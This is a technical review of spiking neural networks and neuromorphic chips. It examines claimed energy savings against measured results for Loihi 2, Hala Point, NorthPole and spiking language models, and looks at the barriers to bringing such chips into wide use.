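For VGG16 at T = 4 and a spike rate of 6.43%, the usual formula gives 4.6 ÷ (0.9 × 4 × 0.0643), an energy saving of about 20 times, while the matched comparison gives a slight loss. The table also lists the other methods' results at that spike rate.

| Method | SNN energy ÷ conventional energy |
|---|---|
| Operation count, 32-bit rival | 0.05 |
| Same, with an addition counted as two-thirds of a multiply-and-add | 0.17 |
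| Ottati and colleagues' model, 8-bit rival, both networks skipping zeros | 0.85 |
| Same, with 3-bit inputs for the rival | 1.2 |
| Yan and colleagues' matched comparison | 1.03 |

Most of the 20-fold saving depends on comparing the spiking network with a QNN on a chip that doesn't skip zeros. Only 16.5% of the QNN's values are non-zero, so skipping the zeros avoids five-sixths of its multiplications. That alone reduces the saving to 3.3-fold.

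Yan and colleagues also modelled a chip that processes the QNN's small numbers bit by bit, with one shifted addition for every bit that is 1. Their quantised VGG16 networks averaged between 1.08 and 1.29 such bits per non-zero value, or about 0.2 additions per connection. The SNN needs 4 × 0.0643, or about 0.26. The supposedly multiplication-heavy QNN can therefore need fewer additions than the SNN.

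Moving the signals then largely determines which network wins. For each input and each step between cores:

SNN: 4 × 0.0643 spikes × 3 pJ = 0.77 pJ

QNN: 3 bits × 0.25 pJ = 0.75 pJ

The ratio of these two numbers is 1.03, almost the same as the full model's result. Reading weights hardly matters in this example because a convolution reuses each weight across the whole image.

### Cheaper spikes

The SNN sends less information than the QNN, about 0.26 bits per input compared with 0.50 if the QNN sends only its non-zero values. But it uses more energy overall because each spike takes so much to send. Yan and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation for all 12 of their VGG16 pairs, varying the energy needed to send a spike.

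| Cost of sending a spike ÷ cost of one bit in a stream | SNN energy ÷ QNN energy | Pairs in which the SNN used less |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.594–0.872 | 12 of 12 |
| 4 | 0.541–1.020 | 11 of 12 |
| 12 (the usual assumption) | 0.987–2.270 | 1 of 12 |
| 64 | 1.316–2.282 | 0 of 12 |

This is the model's best evidence for building special hardware for SNNs. Reducing the energy needed to move a spike from 12 times that of a bit in a stream to 4 times would be enough for nearly every pair. Matching the bit's energy would be hard when each spike carries an address, but it isn't necessary. Several experimental accelerators, including LoAS, SpikeX and Bishop, save energy partly by using less of it to move spikes.

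Energy savings also depend on how far signals travel between cores. In a test with T = 4, a spike rate of 10%, one input at a time and no reuse of weights, the SNN saved energy only if signals travelled less than about half a step between cores on average. Developers can achieve that by keeping connected neurons on the same core, but long-range connections make this harder.

Another option is to send fewer spikes. In time-to-first-spike coding, an active neuron fires only once, and the timing of the spike carries the value. Yan and colleagues estimated that this would lower the ratio to between 0.66 and 1.26, with the SNN using less energy in seven of the 12 cases. They calculated this from the activity of their existing QNNs and did not train new SNNs, so the estimate doesn't show how accurate such networks would be. When Shen and colleagues, who developed the STEP platform, encoded input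 images this way, Spikformer's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 13 points, about as much as it did with spike rates.

### Spiking transformers

Transformers are less favourable to spikes than image networks because more of their neurons are active. In Yan and colleagues' tests on language tasks, the spike rate was around 30% for T = 3 and above. At that rate, sending a continuous stream of zeros and ones is cheaper than sending separate spikes. The SNN sends T bits for each value, while the QNN sends only as many as it needs to represent the number:

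SNN energy ÷ QNN energy ≈ T ÷ (log₂(T + 1), rounded up)

This gives 1.5 at T = 3 and 3.75 at T = 15. For a spiking version of the 7-billion-parameter language model Llama-2, the full calculation gave 3.79 at T = 15.

Shen and colleagues found a much smaller difference for image transformers. They compared three networks of the same size, with the quantized neural network (QNN) doing its arithmetic bit by bit.

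| Energy in millijoules | Arithmetic | Memory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit transformer | 41.77 | 1.39 | 43.16 |
| Quantised transformer | 16.34 | 0.17 | 16.51 |
| Spiking transformer | 11.57 | 5.59 | 17.16 |

The spiking transformer uses less energy for arithmetic but more in total, because it has to save its voltages at every step. Shen and colleagues assumed 32 bits for each voltage. With 24 bits, the most that Loihi 2 allows, the memory figure would fall to 4.19 millijoules and the total to 15.76, so the spiking transformer would use less energy than the other network. But their model doesn't include the energy for reading weights or routing spikes. The two totals are too close for this calculation to show which network uses less energy.

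In defence of spiking language models, *BiSpikCLM* (2026) argues that quantised networks save energy by using smaller numbers, while spiking networks also save energy by doing nothing when no spike arrives. It argues that this second saving is hard to achieve in quantised networks. Yan and colleagues' quantised image networks are evidence against that claim, at least on chips that can skip the zeros these networks contain.

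*Energy-Efficient and Dequantization-Free Q-LLMs* (2025) calculates that a spiking scheme for quantised language models uses up to 78.5% less energy than GPTQ, a popular compression method. The calculation includes the energy used to move data. But GPTQ compresses only the weights and leaves the values passed between layers at higher precision, so the comparison isn't evenly matched.

### Energy relative to expressivity

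All these comparisons assume that a fair rival has the same layers as the SNN. Kranzlmüller, Esser and Kutyniok (2026), in *Towards an Expressivity-Normalized Energy-Demand Comparison of ANNs, RNNs, and SNNs*, instead compare networks by how complicated a function they could represent. A network divides its possible inputs into regions and treats all the inputs in a region in the same simple way, so more regions allow a more complicated function. The largest possible numbers of regions are:

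conventional network: 2^(layers × width)

recurrent network: 2^(T × layers × width)

SNN: 2^(T × width)

Kranzlmüller and colleagues divide each network's energy by the exponent. Their energy model includes memory access, so a multiply-and-add uses only about 1.6 times as much energy as an addition. They find that SNNs do better on this measure above certain thresholds of width and sparsity, and that the effect of depth depends on the other settings.

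In one of the paper's standard settings, the SNN has one layer of ten neurons and runs for 100 steps, with half of the neurons silent at each step. The conventional network has five layers of ten neurons each and receives the whole sequence at once. By the paper's formulas, the SNN uses almost 13 times as much energy. It still counts as more efficient because its exponent is 1,000, while the conventional network's is 50.

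These exponents are upper limits that real networks may not reach. When Kranzlmüller and colleagues counted the regions in small networks, the number grew considerably faster with width in conventional networks than in SNNs. The conventional networks in the comparison also used no quantisation and skipped no zeros. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that an SNN would use less energy on a real task.

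SNNs compare more favourably with recurrent networks, which also process one time step after another. When each network has one layer of ten neurons, the limits on regions are equal, and the same formulas put the SNN's energy use at 38% of the recurrent network's.

### Sound, video and event cameras

For a still image, an SNN's extra time steps only add overhead. Sound and video unfold in time, so a conventional network also has to run repeatedly. Ottati and colleagues calculated that, with 1,024 inputs, a spiking neuron needs 2.92 nJ per step and a simple recurrent unit needs 5.37 nJ. If both take the same number of steps and are equally sparse, the SNN keeps its advantage however long the sequence is.

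But an SNN may not be able to use such long steps. Ottati and colleagues cite earlier work on recognising spoken keywords, in which an SNN that counted spikes was only 9% more efficient than a conventional network because its inputs had to fire 2,500 times a second. An SNN that used spike timing was 84% more efficient, but it worked on fixed windows of 75 milliseconds, which Ottati and colleagues consider unsuitable for real-time use.

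The case for SNNs is stronger with event cameras, which send nothing while the scene stays the same. *SynSacc* (2026) used simulated recordings from such a camera to train an SNN to recognise eye movements. The SNN's second layer averaged only 0.33 spikes, while the equivalent conventional network calculated every value. The paper compares only operation counts, and a conventional network that skipped zeros would also have performed fewer operations.

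Ottati and colleagues' energy figures give a rough idea of the possible saving at brain-like firing rates. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs that each fire once a second, and a chip updates its voltage every millisecond. Processing the spikes takes about 2.5 nJ a second and updating the voltage takes 5.3 nJ, a total of 7.8 nJ. A conventional unit with 1,000 inputs, a fifth of them non-zero, would use about 31 nJ a second on video with 30 frames a second. Below about eight frames a second, the conventional unit would use less energy than the spiking neuron.

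The fourfold saving over a network that already skips zeros depends on very rare spikes. Each input in this example fires in 0.1% of time steps. The SNNs that Yan and colleagues trained fired in at least 5% of time steps, and usually in far more when they processed language.

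## Measured efficiency, from sensors to language models

Measurements on working hardware are rarer than calculations, but they can include idle power and the energy used to move data on and off the chip. Many of the detailed measurements are of Intel's two generations of Loihi chips, often made by Intel's own staff. The usual comparison is with the Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA GPU module for robots and cameras that draws up to 15 watts.

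### Sensing, control and optimisation

The largest efficiency gains have come on small problems. *Advancing Neuromorphic Computing With Loihi* (Davies, Wild and colleagues, 2021) collected results from the first Loihi chip, which processed one input at a time and was about as accurate as the systems it was compared with. The paper often combines energy and speed in one number, the energy-delay product, which is the energy used multiplied by the time taken. A chip that uses a tenth of the energy and half the time has an energy-delay product 20 times lower.

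On this measure, a robot-arm controller that learned on the chip to cope with heavy objects did about 100 times better than a CPU. A network for robot navigation did 83 times better than a small GPU, almost entirely because it used less energy, since it ran at about the same speed.

The most extreme figure is for sparse coding, which means rebuilding an image from as few patterns as possible, chosen from a fixed set. On Loihi, each pattern has its own neuron. Neurons whose patterns fit the image suppress competing neurons, and only a few still fire after a short burst of activity. Davies (2019), who leads Intel's neuromorphic research, told a conference that Loihi used about a million times less energy for this task than a Core i7 desktop CPU and was over 10,000 times faster.

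The later survey describes how Intel made this kind of comparison. Loihi and the CPU both had to get within about 1% of the best possible answer. For larger images, Loihi reused one set of patterns across the whole picture, but the CPU's program didn't, so the CPU had much more work to do. The survey's energy figures also cover only dynamic energy, the part a chip uses on top of its idle power.

Ordinary feedforward networks, which pass each input through their layers once, gained little or nothing overall from running on Loihi. Some small ones used up to 100 times less energy, but large ones that spread over several chips ran much more slowly than on conventional hardware. Davies and colleagues also write that a synaptic operation on Loihi takes more energy than a multiply-and-add on a typical specialised AI chip, because Loihi has to support sparse connections. Researchers usually estimate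 SNN energy with a formula that sets a synaptic operation at about a fifth of the energy of a multiply-and-add.

A result from November 2026 shows that large gains on small tasks aren't limited to Intel. *Neuromorphic Chip Decodes Brain's Emotion Waves* (Neuroscience News, 2026) reports that engineers at the Beijing Institute of Technology built an SNN that recognises emotions from EEG, electrical recordings made through the scalp. Each classification takes 18 microseconds and 2.66 microjoules, 97.5% less energy than EEGNet, a standard conventional network. Accuracy reached 96.85% on the best of five datasets. The team measured this on an FPGA rather than the purpose-built chip the headline implies. About 35% of the neurons fired, which halved the computation compared with a dense network. Skipping silent neurons therefore explains only a small part of the 40-fold energy saving, and the rest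 presumably comes from the network's design and circuits.

### Intel's "100 times less energy"

When Intel announced Hala Point in 2024, it wrote that Loihi systems can run AI and solve optimisation problems with "100 times less energy" than CPUs and GPUs. In the small print, it cites the 2021 survey and *Efficient Video and Audio processing with Loihi 2* (Shrestha, Timcheck and colleagues, 2023). The 2023 paper tested the newer chip on video, speech and signal processing.

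The video task used PilotNet, a nine-layer network that predicts a car's steering angle from a dashboard camera. Successive frames are similar, so neurons in Intel's version send only changes. If a neuron last sent the value 50 and its threshold is 5, it sends nothing at 53, but at 57 it sends the difference, 7. These messages are whole numbers rather than all-or-nothing spikes. The method cut synaptic operations by a factor of 12.

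| Hardware | Precision | Batch size | Energy per frame (mJ) | Delay (ms) | Steering error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2, frames already on the chip | 8-bit | 1 | 0.09 | 1.2 | 0.035 |
| Loihi 2, frames sent from outside | 8-bit | 1 | 1.26 | 65.4 | 0.035 |
| Jetson | 32-bit | 1 | 21.94 | 5.8 | 0.024 |
| Jetson | 8-bit | 1 | 13.72 | 3.4 | 0.025 |
| Jetson | 8-bit | 16 | 5.31 | 18.9 | 0.025 |

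At 8-bit precision and one frame at a time, Loihi 2 used about 150 times less energy than the Jetson. The advantage fell to 59 times when the Jetson processed 16 frames together, and to 11 times when Loihi 2 had to receive its frames from outside the chip. In that last case the Jetson was 19 times faster, though Shrestha and colleagues attribute this to the software that sent frames to the chip. Loihi 2's mean squared error, computed in radians, was 40% higher in every case.

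*Sigma-Delta Neural Network Conversion on Loihi 2* (2025) reports a second run of Intel's trained network with newer software. Frames sent from outside the chip took 2.5 milliseconds instead of 65, which supports Intel's explanation. But when the frames were already on the chip, processing each one used 1.06 mJ, about 12 times Intel's figure.

The likely reason is that Intel processed several frames at once. Its run handled 7,404 frames a second and each frame took 1.21 milliseconds, so about nine frames were on the chip at a time, one for each layer. The second run probably processed one frame at a time. No ordinary car camera delivers 7,404 frames a second, so the second result seems closer to what a car would get. By that result, the saving over the unbatched 8-bit Jetson is about 13 times.

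Comparing idle power gives a similar result. At 30 frames a second, both chips would be idle most of the time. If they drew the same idle power as in Intel's tests, Loihi 2 would use about 5.5 mJ per frame and the Jetson about 75 mJ, a 14-fold difference.

To remove noise from speech, Loihi 2 used 29 mJ per second of sound and the Jetson used 2,143 mJ, or 74 times as much. However, they ran different networks. The Jetson ran a Microsoft network with 32-bit numbers, while Loihi 2 ran an Intel network that used 8-bit numbers, had a fifth as many parameters and needed just over a tenth of the computation. Intel's network also cleaned the sound slightly better (12.5 decibels against 11.9). Over 95% of the Jetson's energy was idle power, because a GPU has very little to do when it processes one stream of sound in real time. Counting only dynamic energy, the Jetson used 27 times as much as Loihi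 2.

In the signal-processing task, which was to split a sound into its frequencies, Loihi 2 used over 1,500 times less energy than a Core i9 CPU working at 32 bits. The CPU was nearly twice as fast and its output was more accurate, with a correlation of 0.98 compared with 0.94 for Loihi 2.

Intel's hundredfold figure is real, but it applies to favourable cases. For a camera with an ordinary frame rate, a saving of 10 to 15 times looks more realistic.

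### Fifteen trillion operations per watt

Intel also wrote that Hala Point exceeds 15 trillion 8-bit operations per second per watt on conventional networks, and reaches up to 20 quadrillion operations per second. Intel tested a network of 14,784 layers with 2,048 neurons each, with 90% of the connections removed and 10% of the neurons active at a time. The input was random noise, so the test did not measure accuracy on any task.

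Hala Point can't have carried out 20 quadrillion operations a second, since Intel rates it at 380 trillion synaptic operations. The figure probably counts everything that the full, dense network would have required. With a tenth of the connections and a tenth of the neurons active, the machine had to do only about one operation in a hundred:

15 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.15 trillion operations per second per watt

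A B200 is rated at 4.5 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second per watt. Hala Point is therefore about three times as efficient if skipped operations count, and about a thirtieth as efficient if they don't. Counting them is reasonable for a network that does its job just as well with 1% of the work, but it's unclear from a test on noise whether this network would. Hala Point reaches its speed without batches, while a B200 that processes one input at a time uses less than 1% of its arithmetic capacity.

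### NeuroBench

These comparisons use different tasks, baselines and measurement methods. Researchers from more than 50 institutions, including Intel, proposed common rules in *NeuroBench* (Yik, Van den Berghe and colleagues, 2023).

Their benchmark has two tracks. The system track measures time and energy on real hardware, and its rules would prevent several of the problems above. Entrants must report accuracy, speed and power for every run, and the speed and power figures must include preparing the input. One task is to tell from a one-second recording whether the microphone is in an airport, a park, a bus or street traffic, with the recordings arriving one at a time. Entrants may use any network, because neuromorphic software and hardware are hard to separate. There is no minimum accuracy, but the leaderboard groups entries by accuracy.

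The algorithm track needs no special hardware. It measures memory use and counts only the operations that a chip able to skip zeros would have to perform. Its first results depended heavily on the task. A conventional network needed 3,836 multiply-and-adds for each prediction of a monkey's movements from 96 channels of brain recordings, while an equally accurate SNN needed 276 additions. When Yik and colleagues modified the SNN to make it more accurate, it needed about a hundred times as many operations.

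One network for detecting objects with an event camera combined conventional and spiking layers. It was much smaller than the best conventional network but scored only 0.271, compared with 0.429. Its spiking layers did less than 2% of the operations, so special circuits for spikes would hardly have helped.

### A language model on Loihi 2

Abreu and colleagues ran the main part of a 370-million-parameter language model on Loihi 2. They describe it as the first modern language model to run on neuromorphic hardware. They chose a "MatMul-free" design, which replaces matrix multiplication with simpler operations. Every large weight matrix contains only the values −c, 0 and c, so the chip can add or subtract inputs instead of multiplying them.

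The model also does without attention, the part of a transformer that looks back at all the earlier text. Each unit keeps a running state instead:

h[t] = f · h[t−1] + (1 − f) · c[t]

Here c[t] is new information from the current token, and f, which the model recalculates for each token, sets how much of the old state remains, as the leak does in a spiking neuron. The state doesn't grow as the text gets longer, so the model's speed and energy per token stay the same. The units exchange 16-bit numbers instead of spikes, so this is a conventional recurrent network running on a neuromorphic chip.

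Each of the model's 24 blocks takes up one chip. The table compares the model with other small models. For generating text, the table gives each model's best speed and best energy figure across texts of 500 to 16,000 tokens. All the systems handled one request at a time, and the other models used 16-bit numbers.

| Model and hardware | Writing, tokens per second | Writing, mJ per token | Reading 500 tokens, mJ per token | Reading 16,000 tokens, mJ per token |
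|---|---|---|---|---|
| MatMul-free, 370 million, 24 Loihi 2 chips | 41.5 | 405 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| MatMul-free, 370 million, one H100 | 13.5 | 9,800 | 6.1 | 0.9 |
| Transformer, 370 million, one H100 | 22.9 | 5,500 | 11.3 | 3.8 |
| Llama-style, 400 million, Jetson | 15.2 | 719 | 11.7 | 11.5 |
| Qwen2-500M, Jetson | 15.4 | 785 | 17.9 | 5.3 |

Loihi 2 generated text almost three times as fast as the Jetson and used a little over half as much energy. It took 99 milliseconds to process a 500-token prompt and begin its response, compared with 659 milliseconds for the Llama-style model on the Jetson.

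Reading is easier than writing because all the tokens are available at the start, so the hardware can process many at once. This favours the H100 on long texts. At 4,000 tokens it used 2.5 mJ per token, less than Loihi 2 running the same model. At 16,000 tokens it used a quarter as much energy as Loihi 2 and read 13 times faster.

The H100's text-generation results look poor mainly because the GPU was underused. At 16 bits, the model's weights fill about 0.74 GB, which an H100 can read from memory in 0.2 milliseconds. Memory bandwidth would therefore allow about 4,500 tokens a second, over 300 times the measured speed. Most of the delay probably came from starting many small programs one after another. The "14 times less energy" that Abreu and colleagues report against the H100 is therefore a poor guide to what the GPU could do with better software or more users.

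Idle power was a problem for Loihi 2 as well. When the model generates text, each token has to pass through all 24 blocks before the next one can start, so one chip works while the other 23 sit idle, but the system still drew about 17 watts. Based on single-chip tests, the team had expected 59 mJ per token and 71 tokens a second. They hope further work will bring the full system closer to those figures.

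The researchers call the implementation preliminary and describe its efficiency figures as estimates, though they measured the power of the 24-chip system directly. The first and last layers, which turn tokens into numbers and back, did not run on Loihi 2, and the last layer would need about seven more chips. The Jetson's models could also have used 8-bit or 4-bit weights, which would have reduced the memory traffic that slows them down. This might remove Loihi 2's energy advantage in generating text, which is less than twofold.

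The MatMul-free model is also less accurate than Qwen2-500M, averaging 39.6% on six tests of language and common sense, compared with 51.1%. Guessing would score about 33%, so Qwen2-500M is nearly three times as far above chance. Abreu and colleagues attribute much of the gap to Qwen2-500M's better training, which is plausible, since a transformer trained like the MatMul-free model averaged only 41.1%. Switching the MatMul-free model to Loihi's number formats barely changed its average, which was 39.8% in a GPU simulation of those formats.

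The 370-million-parameter model uses 24 chips, so each chip holds about 15 million parameters. At the same density, a model with a trillion parameters would need about 65,000 chips, or 56 Hala Points. If each chip drew 0.7 watts, as in the small model when generating text, they would use about 45 kilowatts in total. Two B200 GPUs could store the same trillion weights at two bits per weight.

### Why batches narrow the advantage

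A GPU uses much of its energy on things that don't depend on how many inputs it handles, such as fetching weights and staying switched on. A batch shares that energy:

energy per input = shared energy ÷ batch size + energy for that input alone

A neuromorphic chip stores its weights where it uses them, so it gains less from batching, which lets inputs share the work of fetching weights. In an extreme example from Davies and colleagues, a recurrent network read handwritten digits pixel by pixel, and the first Loihi's energy-delay product was 60,000 times better than a GPU's at a batch size of one. The advantage fell to 37-fold when the GPU used larger batches.

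*Accelerating Linear Recurrent Neural Networks for the Edge with Unstructured Sparsity* (2025) reports a similar effect for another speech-denoising network. Loihi 2, with 8-bit weights and 16-bit signals, used 1,128 microjoules per time step. A Jetson working at 32 bits used 36,528 microjoules per step when it processed steps one at a time, and 3,720 when it processed ten at once. By the formula above, almost all of the Jetson's energy was shared, and it would match Loihi 2 if it processed about 35 steps at once. But the network must respond within 8 milliseconds, and waiting for 35 steps of sound would probably take far longer.

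Some networks are hard to batch even when there is time. *A Complete Pipeline for deploying SNNs with Synaptic Delays on Loihi 2* (2025) tested networks that recognise spoken digits and whose synapses delay spikes by different amounts. A GPU has to store the delayed spikes for every input in the batch, and it can access them quickly only if they fit into 2 megabytes of cache. The Jetson therefore had to use smaller batches, which raised its energy use about sixfold, while delays made little difference on Loihi 2.

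A company that serves a language model to thousands of users can easily fill its batches. The H100's figures for reading a prompt give a rough idea of how much energy batched writing might use, because in both cases the GPU applies each weight to many tokens at once. Reading 500 tokens took 6.1 mJ per token. Writing for 500 users at once would take more, since each user has a separate state, but it would have to take 66 times as much to reach Loihi 2's 405 mJ.

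Loihi 2 could also become more efficient by serving more users at once. Their tokens could pass through the chips one after another, as the tokens of a prompt do when Loihi 2 processes it at 3.7 mJ per token. But the chips would have to store a separate state for each user, and they have little spare memory.

### NorthPole

IBM's NorthPole chip runs quantised networks without spikes and serves several users at once. In 2024, IBM ran a 3-billion-parameter model on 16 NorthPole cards with 4-bit numbers. The cards produced 28,356 tokens a second and drew 672 watts, which works out to about 24 mJ per token. That figure excludes the server, which draws about 600 watts even when idle.

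DeBole and colleagues followed this in 2025 with an 8-billion-parameter model on 84 cards, and this time the power measurement included the servers. The system drew 10 kilowatts and served 28 users, each of whom received a token every 2.8 milliseconds. Including the time spent processing prompts as long as the answers, it generated 9,552 tokens a second, using about 1 joule per token. The model used 8-bit signals and 4-bit weights, and averaged 56.8% on 19 benchmarks, compared with 56.4% for the 16-bit original. IBM had to retrain it for up to two weeks on eight H100s to reach that accuracy.

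The energy per token is over 40 times higher than in the 2024 result, although the model is less than three times as large. The new system has five times as many cards and produces about a third as many tokens, and its energy figure includes the servers.

On-chip memory limits NorthPole's batch size because each user needs space for a record of the text so far. When IBM doubled the maximum text length to 4,096 tokens, the system could serve only 14 users and its output fell by half. At the same power, each token would have used twice as much energy.

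DeBole and colleagues did not test a GPU, so any comparison is rough. A B200 GPU could read 8 GB of 8-bit weights in about a millisecond. With 28 users, that would allow up to 27,000 tokens a second, or 37 mJ per token at full power. At a tenth of that speed, the GPU would still use only 370 mJ per token, plus a share of its server's energy. NorthPole's older manufacturing process puts it at a disadvantage, but these results don't show that it saves energy over a 2025 GPU when both serve many users.

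### Spiking language models that ran on GPUs

The larger spiking language models, including Pan and colleagues' SpikingBrain models, have run on GPUs, and their energy savings have only been calculated. *SpikingBrain2.0* (2026), which introduces the next version, describes the original 7-billion-parameter model's energy saving, more than 40-fold relative to 16-bit multiply-and-adds, as "theoretical".

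Much of this saving comes from the choice of baseline, as with smaller SNNs. By Horowitz's figures, a 16-bit floating-point multiply-and-add uses over six times as much energy as an 8-bit integer one, so the same calculation with an 8-bit baseline would give only about a sixfold saving.

In September 2026, Zhao, Omidi and colleagues extended time-to-first-spike coding to a model with 1.5 billion parameters (*Large Language Models with At Most One Spike per Neuron*). Each neuron has a time window with a reference point in the middle. A spike before that point represents a positive number, a spike after it represents a negative one, and the time between the spike and the point gives the number's size. This lets a single spike represent either a positive or a negative value, and transformers need both.

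Zhao and colleagues trained spiking versions of two older models, BERT and GPT-2, on eight H100 GPUs. The largest spiking GPT-2 averaged 49.5% on common-sense tests, compared with 51.6% for the original. It did much worse at predicting text, with accuracy falling from 51.2% to 39.4% on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage. They think that small timing errors build up over a long passage, and they consider this gap the main open problem for such models.

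Zhao and colleagues estimated energy use by counting only spikes, without using a neuromorphic chip. The spiking BERT sends 0.80 spikes per neuron for each input, compared with 1.2 for SpikeLM and 3.2 for SpikingBERT, two earlier spiking versions. The estimate leaves out memory, communication between cores and the circuits needed to time each spike. Zhao and colleagues state that it does not establish an advantage over conventional networks.

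No neuron fires more than once, but most do fire. The main exception is one large group in each block, where only 7% of neurons spike. By comparison, the quantised image networks that Yan and colleagues trained had non-zero values in at most about 27% of their units, so limiting each neuron to one spike doesn't by itself make a network sparse.

### Claimed gains and measurements

| System and task | Claimed gain | Baseline | What the researchers measured |
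|---|---|---|---|
| Loihi, sparse coding | About 1,000,000 times less energy | Core i7 CPU | Time and energy on the chip |
| Loihi 2, steering a car | Over 150 times less energy | Jetson, 8-bit, one frame at a time | Energy on the chip: 0.09 mJ per frame in Intel's run, 1.06 mJ in a later one |
| Loihi 2, Intel's speech denoising | 74 times less power | Jetson, 32-bit, with a larger network | Power on the chip, at slightly better sound quality |
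| Hala Point, dense network | Over 15 trillion operations per second per watt | CPUs and GPUs in general | A pruned network fed random noise, probably counting skipped operations |
| Emotion recognition from EEG | 97.5% less energy | EEGNet | Energy and time on an FPGA |
| Loihi 2, 370-million-parameter language model | About 2 times less energy, up to 3 times the speed | 16-bit transformers on a Jetson, one user | Speed and power of 24 chips, without the first and last layers |
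| NorthPole, 8-billion-parameter language model | None against a GPU | None | Speed and power of the whole system with 28 users |
| SpikingBrain, 7 billion parameters | Over 40 times less energy | 16-bit multiply-and-adds | Speed and accuracy on GPUs; energy calculated |
| One-spike BERT | A third less spike energy | SpikeLM, another spiking network | Accuracy on GPUs; energy estimated from spike counts |

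## Bringing a new kind of chip into wide use

Most neuromorphic systems are still research machines. To reach data centres in large numbers, a neuromorphic chip would need factories, memory, customers, good programming tools and a model that runs better on it than on a GPU.

### Compilers and programming tools

A compiler translates a program into instructions for a particular chip. Few GPU users have to think about this step, because NVIDIA's CUDA software and the libraries built on it handle it. The survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) calls software the largest practical barrier facing every alternative to the GPU. *Brain-inspired AI for Edge Intelligence* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about neuromorphic chips.

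Neuromorphic chips differ in the types of neurons they support, how they store connections and how they handle time, so developers often have to rewrite a network when they change chips. Kudithipudi and colleagues want a shared standard like ONNX, a file format that lets developers move conventional neural networks between programs.

The Neuromorphic Intermediate Representation (NIR) is an attempt at a common format for describing spiking neural networks. Researchers have tested it on four hardware platforms and seven simulators, according to *The role of neuromorphic principles in the future of biomedicine and healthcare* (2026). But García Gener and Rollón de Pinedo point out in *SNN-MLIR* (2026) that NIR describes a network without providing a way to run it. Their compiler turns a NIR file into a C program. So far it works only on CPUs and only for fully connected layers in a simple chain,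 without convolutions or feedback loops.

Part of the compiler's job is to keep numbers on a consistent scale. It might store a weight of 0.9 as 115 and a neuron's threshold of 1 as 4,096. Before adding the weight to the neuron's voltage, the program has to multiply it by 32, which gives 3,680, or about 0.9 of the threshold. If a developer writing the program by hand forgot this step, a neuron with no leak would need 36 spikes to fire instead of two, and the program would run without an error message.

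Detailed brain models have even less support. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) found no existing open-source way to transfer a complete set of neurons directly from NeuroML, a standard format for biological models, to Loihi 2.

The research group Epoch AI found that new number formats have taken three to four years to come into wide use. Switching to spikes would probably take longer, because it would change nearly all of a program, while a new number format leaves most of it unchanged.

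### A model worth running

Kudithipudi and colleagues write that most users won't switch to neuromorphic chips unless they can clearly see an advantage. They compare the field with quantum computing, which attracted billions of dollars partly because Shor's algorithm offers a formal speed advantage in factoring numbers. Neuromorphic computing has no such result for an important problem, and they think this has almost certainly affected investment. The tasks that seem to suit it, such as continual learning, are also hard to turn into a series of increasingly difficult benchmarks.

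Nobody can say how long this step typically takes, because it depends on a discovery. Kudithipudi and colleagues think a neuromorphic breakthrough could come from hardware as modest as that used for AlexNet.

### Design, manufacture and memory

The later steps are easier to time. In the table, the figures for chip development and new materials come from Hooker (2020), and the others come from Epoch AI and its *Trends in AI* (2026).

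| Step | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Developing a new chip | 2–3 years, at a cost of $30–80 million |
| Bringing new materials into chips | 10–20 years |
| From making the processor die to shipping the chip | About 16 weeks |
| Building a gigawatt data centre | About 2 years |

A digital neuromorphic chip made with existing processes might therefore reach data centres three to five years after developers found a model worth running, if they developed the software alongside the chip. A chip based on new memory devices could take much longer.

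Factories could easily make the chips for one machine with as many synapses as a human brain. Storing 10^14 synapses with 8-bit weights would take about 6.2 million Loihi 2 chips, which at 31 square millimetres each would cover about 2,700 silicon wafers. Epoch AI estimates that factories supplied 3.2 to 3.5 million advanced wafers for chips shipped in 2025, so one machine would need less than 0.1% of a year's supply, and a thousand machines would need most of it.

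Memory is scarcer than processor silicon. In 2025, NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's supply of high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of DRAM that sit beside an AI processor. They used a similar share of the advanced packaging that connects this memory to the processor, but only about 12% of the advanced processor dies. Memory's share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, according to Epoch AI.

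A neuromorphic chip that keeps all its weights on the processor die avoids this shortage. But on-chip memory takes up far more silicon per bit than DRAM and has shrunk more slowly than logic circuits, as John Hennessy of Stanford notes in *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI* (2026). Chips with outside memory, such as SpiNNaker2, would still have to compete for DRAM.

### What customers would save

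NVIDIA supplies over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). AI companies spend much less on energy than on hardware, so a rival would need to offer more than lower electricity bills to win over NVIDIA's customers.

According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, GPUs use about 40% of an AI data centre's power. A B200 GPU drawing 1,000 watts therefore accounts for about 2,500 watts in total. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs about $2,200 a year, while leading AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each. Electricity savings would take many years to cover the price of even a chip that used no energy.

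The proportional savings would also be smaller for a whole data centre than for the chip itself. If a new chip did the same work with a tenth of the energy and nothing else in the data centre changed, total power use would fall by only 36%. In practice, cooling would use less power too, but other processors and network equipment would still need power.

Energy matters more when a company can't get enough of it. Ostrovsky (2026) reports in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that grid connections have delayed new data centres. A more efficient chip would let a company do more computing with the connection it already has. But Ostrovsky expects companies that can pay for chips to find the power, as xAI did when it used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt site online in 122 days.

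### The hardware lottery

Spiking networks may have done poorly because they were a bad fit for the available chips and software. The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker introduced the term "hardware lottery" to describe how a research idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

Hooker uses deep learning as an example. Researchers had developed its main methods decades before it took off, but they lacked suitable hardware until they started using GPUs, which were designed for video games. Capsule networks, an alternative design for recognising images, run reasonably well on CPUs but badly on GPUs, because some of their operations don't fit matrix multiplication. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) points out that the lottery can also speed up progress by concentrating effort on methods that already run well.

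There is good evidence that a lack of hardware holds back spiking networks. *SpikON* (2026) presents an accelerator for training them and reports 7.2 times the training throughput of Apple's M4 GPU and 11.5 times its energy efficiency. Researchers with such hardware could try many more designs, but the result doesn't show that a spiking network would then beat a conventional one.

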